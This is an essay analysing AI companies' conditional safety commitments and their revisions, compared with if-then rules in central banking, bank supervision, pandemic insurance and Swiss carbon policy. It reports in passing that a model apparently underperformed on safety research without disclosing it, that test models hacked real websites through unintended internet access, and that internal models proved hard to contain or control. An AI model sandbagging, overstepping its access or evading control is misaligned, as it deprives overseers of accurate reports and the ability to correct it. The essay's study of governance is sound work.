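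Mowshowitz finds it "odd, even now" that Anthropic leaves cyber risks out of its core threats, though he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. He expects leading companies to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it technically has not. Anthropic's conduct supports this expectation, so the public may still be protected from a threat that the list omits. But Ada could not have counted on that protection when she voted for a commitment, because the company had made no promise about cyberattacks.

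### The lawsuits over chatbots

On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

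These harms are not among OpenAI's three tracked categories, though developers were aware of them. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic listed suicide, self-harm and the encouragement of users' delusions as matters for its safeguards research, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that concentrating on a few catastrophic risks would produce better safeguards and analysis than dividing its staff among many.

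Keeping persuasion on OpenAI's list might not have helped either. In Karnofsky's proposed test, an expert tries to use AI to change votes more cheaply than advertising or canvassing would. A model could do badly on that test and still agree with a vulnerable user's delusions over weeks of conversation.

An if-then commitment would have been a poor fit in any case. In his primer, Karnofsky excluded risks that build up over many relatively small incidents, which he thought companies might handle best by reacting to problems as they noticed them. If the allegations are true, ordinary models already had the harmful ability, so developers had no future capability to wait for and needed protections for every user from the start.

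A commitment could still use a different condition, such as the incident reports that Painter suggested or the rate of serious complaints per million users. A company could then respond to harms it hadn't predicted, but only after some people had suffered them. That may be the best available approach to harms that accumulate gradually, but it would be a bad approach to the risk that a model helps someone start a pandemic.

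### Safeguards that work against many threats

Karnofsky argues that a commitment can be useful even if it lists the wrong threats. Many threats call for the same safeguards, so preparing for one may protect the public against others that nobody has considered. His main example is strong security for a model's weights, which keeps thieves from using the model for any purpose, including those the developer didn't list.

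A safeguard adopted for one threat can also protect against an unlisted one, but only if it is in place when the unlisted threat arrives. If a company commits to securing a model's weights once the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the model becomes dangerous in some other way a year earlier, the safeguard will come a year late. The company therefore has to list the threat that will come first, even if it doesn't list every threat.

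Other safeguards are less general. Anthropic's classifiers at first blocked only information about biological weapons, and the company had to decide what else to block before extending them. Neither weapons classifiers nor secure weights would stop a chatbot from encouraging a user's delusion.

### Triggers based on general capability

A developer can also choose a trigger that gives warning of many threats at once. Painter sees automated AI research as a reason for strict safeguards. If models can improve themselves, he argues, nobody can confidently predict what they will be unable to do a few months later, so a developer can't rule out any of the other threats. Karnofsky adds that companies are likely to train their models for AI research before other kinds of research. He also mentions possible triggers based on models' ability to plan, coordinate and evade oversight.

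Anthropic's current policy uses this reasoning. Its threshold for automated research covers several fields, but for now the company tests only for AI research, because it expects that field to suit models' current strengths and finds progress there easier to assess.

These triggers replace a forecast of each threat with a forecast of the order in which threats will emerge, which can also be wrong. Astra, for example, reached OpenAI's Critical level through cybersecurity. If OpenAI had relied on the Critical level for AI self-improvement to warn of every other threat, it would have had no warning of the cybersecurity threat. A lower self-improvement threshold might have provided that warning, but it would also have required costly safeguards earlier. Triggers based on computing power have the same problem in a simpler form.

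A general trigger also gives a developer little guidance on which safeguards to build. Karnofsky suggests preparing for a wide variety of risks, including some that seem speculative today, before AI research becomes automated. The developer then needs another list of threats to decide what to prepare for.

### Duties to look for new threats

A company can promise to keep looking for threats missing from its list instead of trying to get the list right at the start. Google DeepMind says its risk assessments include "systematic risk identification". Anthropic requires each of its Risk Reports to state the criteria it used to choose threats. This requirement helps outsiders challenge omissions, but it doesn't oblige the company to search for them.

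The EU's Code of Practice explicitly requires signatories to list the risks that could stem from their model, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. Signatories must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also take account of what they have learned from models already on the market, and from serious incidents and near misses. The Code's rule on measurable tiers applies to every systemic risk they identify, so a newly discovered threat can become part of an if-then commitment.

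The Code also names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This seems to have affected OpenAI. Its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, has sections on loss of control and harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion, which is closely related to manipulation, from its voluntary list a year earlier.

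The Code includes public health among the types of risk to consider, so a company that signs it could decide that harm to users' mental health is systemic. It could also decide otherwise, since the company makes the first judgement. But it has to reassess that judgement as evidence arrives, and it can use evidence of harm that has already happened, so this approach requires less foresight than a fixed list.

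Searching for problems can reveal ones that ordinary monitoring misses. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three cases in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of past tests, which it began because of an accident at OpenAI that led to the breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

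Even a good search depends on how people define the threat. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's category for misaligned models covers intentional harm but not careless code or honest mistakes. He thinks most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental. He also warns that a company can rule out eight ways for a model to cause a disaster and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Because the company prepared for those eight, its success against them is weak evidence of how it would handle a ninth.

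### The complaint that lists include too much

Sceptics can object that a list of speculative threats turns one side's forecast into policy, since companies then have to pay for tests, and perhaps safeguards, because some people imagined a danger. Karnofsky acknowledges this concern in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), writing that key AI risks are poorly understood and speculative, and that premature pressure to adopt even voluntary standards could obstruct progress. Some people have argued for delaying regulation altogether because the field is immature.

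Ada and Ben's company shows why the complaint has some merit. Both directors voted to cover X because each put its probability above 1.25%. Now suppose they consider 20 more threats, each with the same costs and potential harm as X. Ada gives each a 5% chance of arriving within three years, and Ben gives each 0.5%. Ada expects to gain $30 million from covering each threat, or $600 million in total, while Ben expects to lose $6 million on each, or $120 million in total. Although they could agree to cover X without agreeing on timelines, their different forecasts keep them from agreeing on the other 20 threats.

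Sharing safeguards would hardly change Ben's mind, because he would want each new threat to have at least a 1% chance of arriving even if its safeguards cost nothing extra. Sharing tests would make more difference. If one set of tests covered five threats for the same $10 million, his minimum chance for each threat would fall to 0.25%, and he would vote for the longer list too.

Karnofsky replies that the lists are like early versions of a product, which companies should publish quickly and then improve. He contrasts AI with nuclear power, where American regulators can concentrate on a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor's core. AI could affect far more areas of life, and he thinks a similarly mature understanding of its risks could take decades. He would rather judge companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

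Companies have revised their lists since 2023, and Anthropic reduced its response to replication when that threat came to seem less urgent. But a company can also drop a threat just as its models approach a limit, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it did so because its forecast improved or because the change was convenient. A company can make its case more credible by publishing its reasons, as Anthropic did for replication in 2024 but not for cyber operations in 2026.

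Governments can't easily revise a list of threats. Karnofsky notes that every change to legislation brings a new political battle, and suggests that laws require general practices and leave the details to companies. California's SB 53 largely does this. The EU Code leaves companies less choice, because signatories must assess AI manipulation even if they consider it a minor threat.

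## Whether agreement survives when the condition is met

A developer that has chosen its threats, thresholds and tests may do little for years except run the tests. The commitment becomes expensive only when a model reaches a trigger. Ben voted for his company's commitment because he put the chance of reaching a trigger at 3%, and he may change his mind once the company owes $200 million.

When the condition is met, the test results may also be unclear, and the company that bears the burden of keeping the commitment is usually the one that interprets them. Its rivals may have made no such commitment.

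### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when people make it but not when they have to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams to protect them. If people believe this, nobody builds there. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people build because they can foresee this.

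A safety commitment can fail in the same way, because the developer gains goodwill when it makes the promise and pays most of the cost later. The earlier calculations for Ada and Ben left this out by counting harm to the public as harm to the company. Suppose instead that the company bears a tenth of the harm, and that signing earns it goodwill worth $20 million with customers, regulators and job applicants. If the chance of X is 3%, the company expects to spend $16 million and avoid $3 million of harm to itself, so signing leaves it $7 million ahead.

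If X arrives, the company already has the goodwill from making the promise. Keeping it would then cost $200 million and save the company only $100 million, so the company does better to break the promise unless doing so would cost it more than $100 million in fines, lost trust or departing staff.

With these figures, a company that means to keep its word gains from signing only if it thinks the chance of X is below 10%. At Ada's estimate of 60%, it would expect to lose $50 million. So the companies most willing to sign may be the ones that least expect to pay.

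The disagreement about timelines can also return when the company tests a model and the result is unclear. Suppose that before a test, Ada thinks there is a 60% chance that the new model has capability X, and Ben thinks there is a 3% chance. The test then produces a result that is ten times as likely if the model has X as if it does not. Ada's estimate rises to 94%, but Ben's only to 24%.

If we again count all the harm, safeguards that cost $200 million and prevent $1 billion of harm are worth buying when the chance of X is above 20%, so both directors vote for them. If the safeguards cost $500 million, the chance has to be above 50%, and Ben votes no, even though he accepted the same rule as Ada and saw the same result. After an ambiguous test, directors can still agree to buy cheap safeguards but may disagree about expensive ones.

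Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decided whether a model had come too close to a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board their decision before going ahead, but didn't need consent from anyone outside the company. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) points out that breaking the policy carried no penalty except possible damage to the company's reputation.

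Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having new ones take effect only after two years. A developer could do the same with its framework, but it would be unable to correct mistakes in it for two years. Karnofsky makes a similar objection to rigid commitments. If a required safeguard turns out to cost a great deal and reduce risk only slightly, staff may follow the letter of the rule instead of its purpose, and people may turn against safety measures in general.

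A company can therefore have a good reason to revise a commitment, because it has learned something, or a bad one, because keeping the commitment now requires a sacrifice. It often has both reasons at once, and outsiders can't tell from the revised document which one led to the change.

### Anthropic's stricter safeguards in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, without having established that the model needed them. Its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In its report on the decision, Anthropic explained that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the key tests. Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025) that when the company was unsure, it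 wanted to "bias towards caution".

Besides the classifiers that block weapons requests, Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise any access to the model's weights. The company kept the right to relax the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

This is good evidence that a commitment can survive an unclear result. But it is the easier case, like the $200 million safeguards in the example. Anthropic later said it had been able to apply ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost.

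The company had also made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded every insider whom a state had compromised, and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the model's weights, or can request temporary access.

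Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the dangers at this level did not warrant protection against either group, because the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model. Critics replied that the exception might cover a large share of the technical staff, and that outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. They also noted that the same standard was meant to protect models that could automate junior researchers' work, and that a rival would have good reason to steal such models.

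The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic had not met the old standard. They may be right, but the company may also have met it with temporary measures, which its policy allowed, and then decided they were too burdensome to keep. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to tell. Either way, it was able to redefine the "then" part of its commitment about a week before carrying it out.

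Anthropic had already dropped another promise that would have come due with Opus 4. In its first policy, Anthropic promised that before training any model that needed ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said the company had a rigorous process for changing its commitments. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy did not contain the detailed warning tests. The company had recorded the change in the log attached to its March 2025 policy, where few people were likely to notice it.

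### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI reached its own thresholds soon afterwards. On 17 July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for users, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It was the first model to receive OpenAI's safeguards for that level. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and it called the decision a precaution. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations with automated classifiers, and suspended accounts that misused it.

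OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It again said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It monitored for attacks and reserved some advanced uses for customers it had vetted.

This time the decision led to a dispute over compliance. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group said that the framework also called for safeguards in case the model itself acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long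 periods, which it judged GPT-5.3-Codex did not have.

Both sides accepted the High rating but disagreed about what it required. OpenAI had written the rule, and it decided what the rule meant when it released the model. The law at least lets California's attorney general take such a dispute to court, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is far too little to change the decision in the example above, where the company saves $100 million by breaking its promise.

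OpenAI responded more strictly to Astra in August 2026, pausing some internal work before it had settled the model's rating. This shows that a company will sometimes pause part of its work over an unclear result while its competitors continue, though OpenAI was reportedly rewriting the framework at the time.

### How the escape clauses widened

Anthropic's first policy based ASL ratings on a model's danger compared with a world without other advanced AI systems. It was not acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk, even if other companies' models already did. The company said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have made pausing easier.

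In the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic instead said it might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that the extra risk from its own models would then be small.

| Document | When the developer may proceed without the safeguards | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
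| METR's 2023 proposal | Rivals' work poses an unacceptable risk, and the developer has exhausted other ways to stop it | Tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible |
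| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Rivals have not adopted the stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has no clear lead | Explain the decision in a public risk report |

Under the 2024 clause, a company has to judge how close its rivals are and how good their safeguards are, and much of that information is secret. The clause can also release every company at once. If four companies are about to pass the same threshold, each can truthfully cite the other three as grounds for its release.

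Anthropic had also made a pause less likely in other ways. Under the 2025 policy, if its safeguards were not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. It would stop training models as capable as the dangerous one, but could resume once its security was good enough, even if it still could not prevent misuse. Anthropic expected it would rarely need anything stricter.

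### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic could not build security in time for the next thresholds. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, which made part of that case.

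Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version did not include the entry-level threshold, and Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it could not use them to persuade other companies and governments that the danger had arrived. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It had considered defining those safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

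Karnofsky, who led the revision, had wanted it for about a year. He argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good, because some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. He also didn't think a pause would work as a warning, because people would see it as crying wolf while Anthropic could not show whether the risk was low or high. He thought a company would be more persuasive in calling for everyone to stop if it was winning.

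He felt pressure to find models below the line for the same reason. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have forced Anthropic to slow down, a large sacrifice with little visible benefit to the public. His account matters because he worked there and had helped design such policies. But he was also arguing for the change, and the pressure he described supported his case.

Time inconsistency explains part of this. By 2026, Anthropic already had whatever trust its promise had earned, and it would soon have to make the sacrifices the promise required. But the company had also learned that governments were not ready to act. A company that cared only about the public might have made the same revision if it believed that falling behind would leave less careful developers in the lead.

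### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its safety measures could not keep up. It also said it would revise the policy. People disagree about which of these mattered more.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on. He quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had once dismissed a critic of the policy by saying that its conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. He thinks that a policy a company can change whenever it likes is not a commitment. He set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force Anthropic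 to pause, and by April the market probability was close to zero.

Hubinger replied that he had said the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what today's political environment would be like. Karnofsky denied that Anthropic could change the policy at will, pointing out that this revision had taken a year of effort. He had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change a great deal, and he wanted people to judge each change on its merits.

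The two camps disagree less about what Anthropic should have done next. Mowshowitz says that essentially none of the critics wanted the company to pause only because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but he still wanted to hold the company responsible for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule.

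In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reach a mixed verdict. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They came to see the change more favourably after considering the alternatives:

- Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind.
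- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding.
- It could drop the promise openly, explain why and do more to inform the public.

They preferred the last of these, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the added openness. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also said that if the real problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

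Anthropic built its classifiers under pressure from this promise even though it could revise it, so the critics go too far if they mean that a revisable promise is worthless. Such a promise works as long as keeping it is less of a burden to the company than the embarrassment and internal effort of changing it. The ASL-3 safeguards were less of a burden than that, but a pause that might have lasted years would have been a much greater one. The worried side had accepted conditional pauses mainly for cases that might require a long pause, so people like Ada lost the part they valued most.

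### Doubts inside the companies in November 2026

In its April 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. It may soon have to decide whether to do so. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

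The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report relies on what employees told journalists, so it cannot show how widespread these views are. If it is accurate, colleagues who have seen far more of the evidence than outsiders can agree that a model is dangerous and still disagree about how to respond. An if-then commitment is supposed to settle the response in advance. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this for one kind of danger by requiring the company to stop training if merely possessing a model was too risky given its security at the time. The present policy leaves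 more of the decision to whoever leads the company when the danger arises.

### Would people have kept conditions written in 2020?

Some critics propose a thought experiment about "retroactive" commitments. If people had written down in 2020 what would justify halting AI development, they might well have listed a model that deceives its developers or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done such things. OpenAI, for example, found this year that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The critics conclude that developers should act as if they had made those commitments and pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed.

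The argument is partly persuasive. Developers did not stop when this behaviour appeared, and a voluntary promise from 2020 probably would not have made them. A written condition is meant to guard against people getting used to new capabilities, which can happen because each one arrives gradually and the previous one did not cause a disaster.

However, someone who writes the list in 2026 already knows what models have done, and can choose conditions they have met. People in 2020 might have chosen different conditions, and might have chosen badly, because they would have pictured a deceptive model as highly capable in every other way. Early examples of deception came from models that could not have done much damage. Karnofsky thinks that a global pause in 2023, compared with one at about the point the first policy implied, would have deprived researchers of valuable chances to study alignment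 while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Conditions that people actually wrote down are a fairer test. In 2023, Anthropic set its ASL-3 threshold for autonomy at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to self-replication. A year later, it decided that this level of ability did not call for ASL-3. It also offered early guesses about ASL-4, which it warned would probably change. ASL-4 might apply once AI had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or once a model's weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI programme. The best models of late 2026 arguably meet the second description, and perhaps the first. Anthropic no longer uses either as a threshold.

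Changing the replication threshold was probably right. But the example shows that writing a condition requires forecasting which observations will accompany real danger. Whoever writes it may discover years later that either can occur without the other. A promise to obey the old condition regardless would protect the public only if the forecast was good.

### Agreement, enforcement and acting alone

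The biology results are the most direct evidence against agreement surviving once the condition is met. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to bring companies and governments to a shared view of the risk, but found that this mostly did not happen. If Axios's account is right, the split among staff in November is another example, because they disagreed about how to respond to a dangerous model. In both cases, a stronger penalty for breaking promises would not have helped, because people did not agree on what the promise required.

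The change to Anthropic's insider standard and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex are enforcement problems. In each, the company accepted that it had to apply stricter safeguards and then decided for itself what those were. An outside body with the power to interpret the rules could have settled both cases without any forecasts about AI.

The February 2026 revision is mainly evidence against acting alone. Anthropic still believes that the capability calls for the safeguards. It recommends that all leading developers meet demanding standards at the higher thresholds, and GovAI notes that these include security against states, which Anthropic no longer promises by itself. The recommendation is limited evidence of Anthropic's belief, because any company can support a strict rule that nobody is about to impose. Anthropic would be more credible if it campaigned for such a rule as hard as its argument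 implies it should.

A developer that signs alone must also make a forecast that the original argument left out, namely whether its rivals and governments will be ready to act by the time its models reach the threshold. If Ben expects X in 2060, he can assume the world has decades to prepare, so a promise to pause looks safe. If Ada expects X in two years, she has to assume the company will face the decision by itself. Even if they agree on the danger and the safeguards, their different timelines could lead them to disagree about whether one company should promise to stop.

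## How conditional commitments have worked outside AI

Central banks, bank supervisors, insurers, governments and fishing nations have followed if-then rules for years. Official reviews and published data show what happened in six cases. In each, someone chose a quantity to measure and announced in advance what would happen when it reached a set level.

### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

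In December 2012, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, replaced a date with conditions in its guidance on interest rates. Its main rate was close to zero, and Beckner reported that it stopped telling investors to expect the first rise around mid-2015. Instead, the Federal Reserve (2012) expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, it projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed stable.

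If a central bank ties its first interest rate rise to an economic condition instead of a date, investors can revise their own forecasts of the rise when the economy recovers faster or slower than expected. They don't have to wait for the bank to announce a new date.

The Federal Reserve still had a date in mind when it chose its thresholds. It called them consistent with its "earlier date-based guidance", and according to The MReport, its projections did not show the economy reaching them until 2015.

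Unemployment fell much faster than that. By March 2014 it was 6.7%, and the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve again reduces bond purchases, keeps key rate near zero* (2014) reported that officials thought it could reach 6.1% by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve (2014) dropped the threshold that month, saying its policy intentions had not changed. PBS described the replacement as a more qualitative assessment of the labour market and inflation.

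Unemployment fell below 6.5% in April 2014, but the Federal Reserve did not raise its rate until December 2015. The date it had abandoned was wrong by about six months, while the unemployment threshold was crossed about 20 months before the rise. The Federal Reserve broke no promise by waiting, since it had only ruled out raising the rate before unemployment reached the threshold. But an investor who used the threshold to predict the rise would have made a larger error than one who kept using the old date.

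The Bank of England had a similar experience. Its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) record a proposal not to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* (2013) suggested that a rate rise was about three years away.

The Bank also listed three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the promise. Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision* describes them:

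- The Bank judges that inflation is more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months.
- People's medium-term inflation expectations are no longer stable enough.
- The Bank's financial stability committee judges that low rates have become a significant threat.

These are escape clauses, and the first depends directly on a forecast. The 7% figure also depended on one, since the Bank set it about half a percentage point above its uncertain estimate of the equilibrium unemployment rate, roughly the lowest rate the economy can sustain without rising inflation.

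Unemployment was close to 7% within six months. In February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with broader guidance about how much spare capacity the economy had. Its next rate change was a cut in August 2016.

Both banks could easily measure their condition, because the unemployment rate is published. But they misjudged how fast unemployment would fall, and when it fell, they found that the economy still needed low interest rates. Anthropic similarly decided that models at its first threshold for self-replication did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

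### Capital ratios at American banks

Congress gave bank supervisors much less freedom to change their minds. Many banks failed in the 1980s, and critics blamed supervisors for acting too late. Congress responded with a 1991 law that requires them to take "prompt corrective action" when a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it measures how much the bank can lose before its depositors are at risk.

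The law sorts banks into five categories. A bank becomes undercapitalised if, for example, its total capital falls below 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. It must then carry out a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity, a stricter measure of capital, falls to 2% of its total assets, supervisors must generally close it within 90 days.

Supervisors can apply this rule without predicting when a bank will fail. But Congress had to assume that capital would fall early enough, and slowly enough, for supervisors to act.

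GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's auditors, tested that assumption on data from January 2006 to September 2010. In that time, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse, which triggered the rule, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the trigger. The rule therefore took effect before about 92% of failures, but all 270 still cost the national deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets for those 270 banks and 29.1% for the 25 that had not reached the trigger. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

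The main problem was that capital lags behind other signs of trouble. Borrowers may stop paying long before a bank's capital reflects the loss. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.18% of assets at banks that later failed, but 1% at healthy ones. Once a bank reached the trigger, it often had little time left. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters.

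Supervisors had often identified problems at banks well before they failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5% had appeared on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median gap between listing and failure was 631 days. In many cases supervisors took no enforcement action in that time, or acted only in the final days. GAO's sample included only failed banks, so it doesn't show how many sound banks were also listed. A rule that forced supervisors to act on every listing might have imposed large costs on healthy banks.

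The capital rule may also have had benefits that a comparison of failed banks can't show. Officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds, and that the rule helped state regulators close weak banks despite strong pressure to give them more time.

GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans. Regulators raised the required capital ratios in 2013, but GAO found that they had added no other triggers.

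The same weakness reappeared when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, costing the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO, whose *Bank Supervision* (2024) identifies their rapid growth as an earlier sign of risk. From 2019 to 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134%, compared with a median of 33% at similar banks. GAO asked Congress to add triggers that do not depend on capital, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

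### Insurance against pandemics

A late trigger makes the response much more expensive when the danger grows quickly. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization put the cost of an effective response at $5 million in the first month. The estimate rose to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

The World Bank responded by creating the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to the poorest countries quickly. In 2017, the Bank sold bonds and similar contracts to investors, who would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions and would otherwise get it back with interest.

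The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. They included:

- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak;
- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- exponential growth in the number of cases, as calculated by an independent company.

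The Bank chose these numbers with the World Health Organization, using historical data on each disease. It did not need to predict when the next pandemic would come. But the conditions depended on assumptions about how an outbreak would spread and how soon reliable data would be available. Investors also had to estimate the chance of a payout to decide what return they wanted.

China reported the new coronavirus on 31 December 2019. The growth calculation needed two weeks of data on top of the 12-week wait, so the insurance could have paid out on 9 April 2020 at the earliest (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *The devil's in the detail*).

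| Event | Date in 2020 | Days after China's report |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible payout | 9 April | 100 |
| Independent company confirms the conditions | 17 April | 108 |
| World Bank's facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries | 27 April | 118 |
| Countries and agencies have received all the money | 30 September | 274 |

The payout was the largest the contract allowed for a coronavirus, and donors had paid only $107.2 million in premiums, so the insurance was a good purchase for them. But it did not work well as emergency funding. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group judged the money "small and not rapid" in *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*.

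The insurance had paid nothing for a large Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The contract required 250 deaths, and also 20 deaths in a second country. By July 2019 about 1,700 people had died in Congo, but neighbouring Uganda had recorded only a few deaths.

The facility also had a separate cash fund, which its steering body could spend at its discretion. The fund provided $50 million for the same outbreak and could move money within days of a decision. In this case, a committee using its judgement released money sooner than was possible under a precise rule, though the committee had less to spend.

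The payout rules were precise because private investors wanted an objective, legally binding description of when they would lose their capital, Meenan explains in *The future of pandemic financing*. He suspects that the growth condition was partly a way to keep premiums down, since each extra condition makes a payout less likely. He also thinks the insurance could easily have paid nothing for COVID-19 if case numbers had followed a slightly different path. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when the contracts ended in July 2020.

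### The Swiss levy on carbon dioxide

Switzerland charges a levy on the carbon dioxide from heating oil, natural gas and other fuels burned for heat. The levy rises automatically if emissions stay too high. It starts at 36 francs a tonne and can rise to at most 120, according to the *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2011), reproduced on droit-bilingue.ch.

Switzerland's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2012) set out in advance when the CO2 levy would rise. For example, the levy would rise to 72 francs in 2016 if emissions in 2014 were above 76% of their 1990 level, or to 84 francs if they were above 78%.

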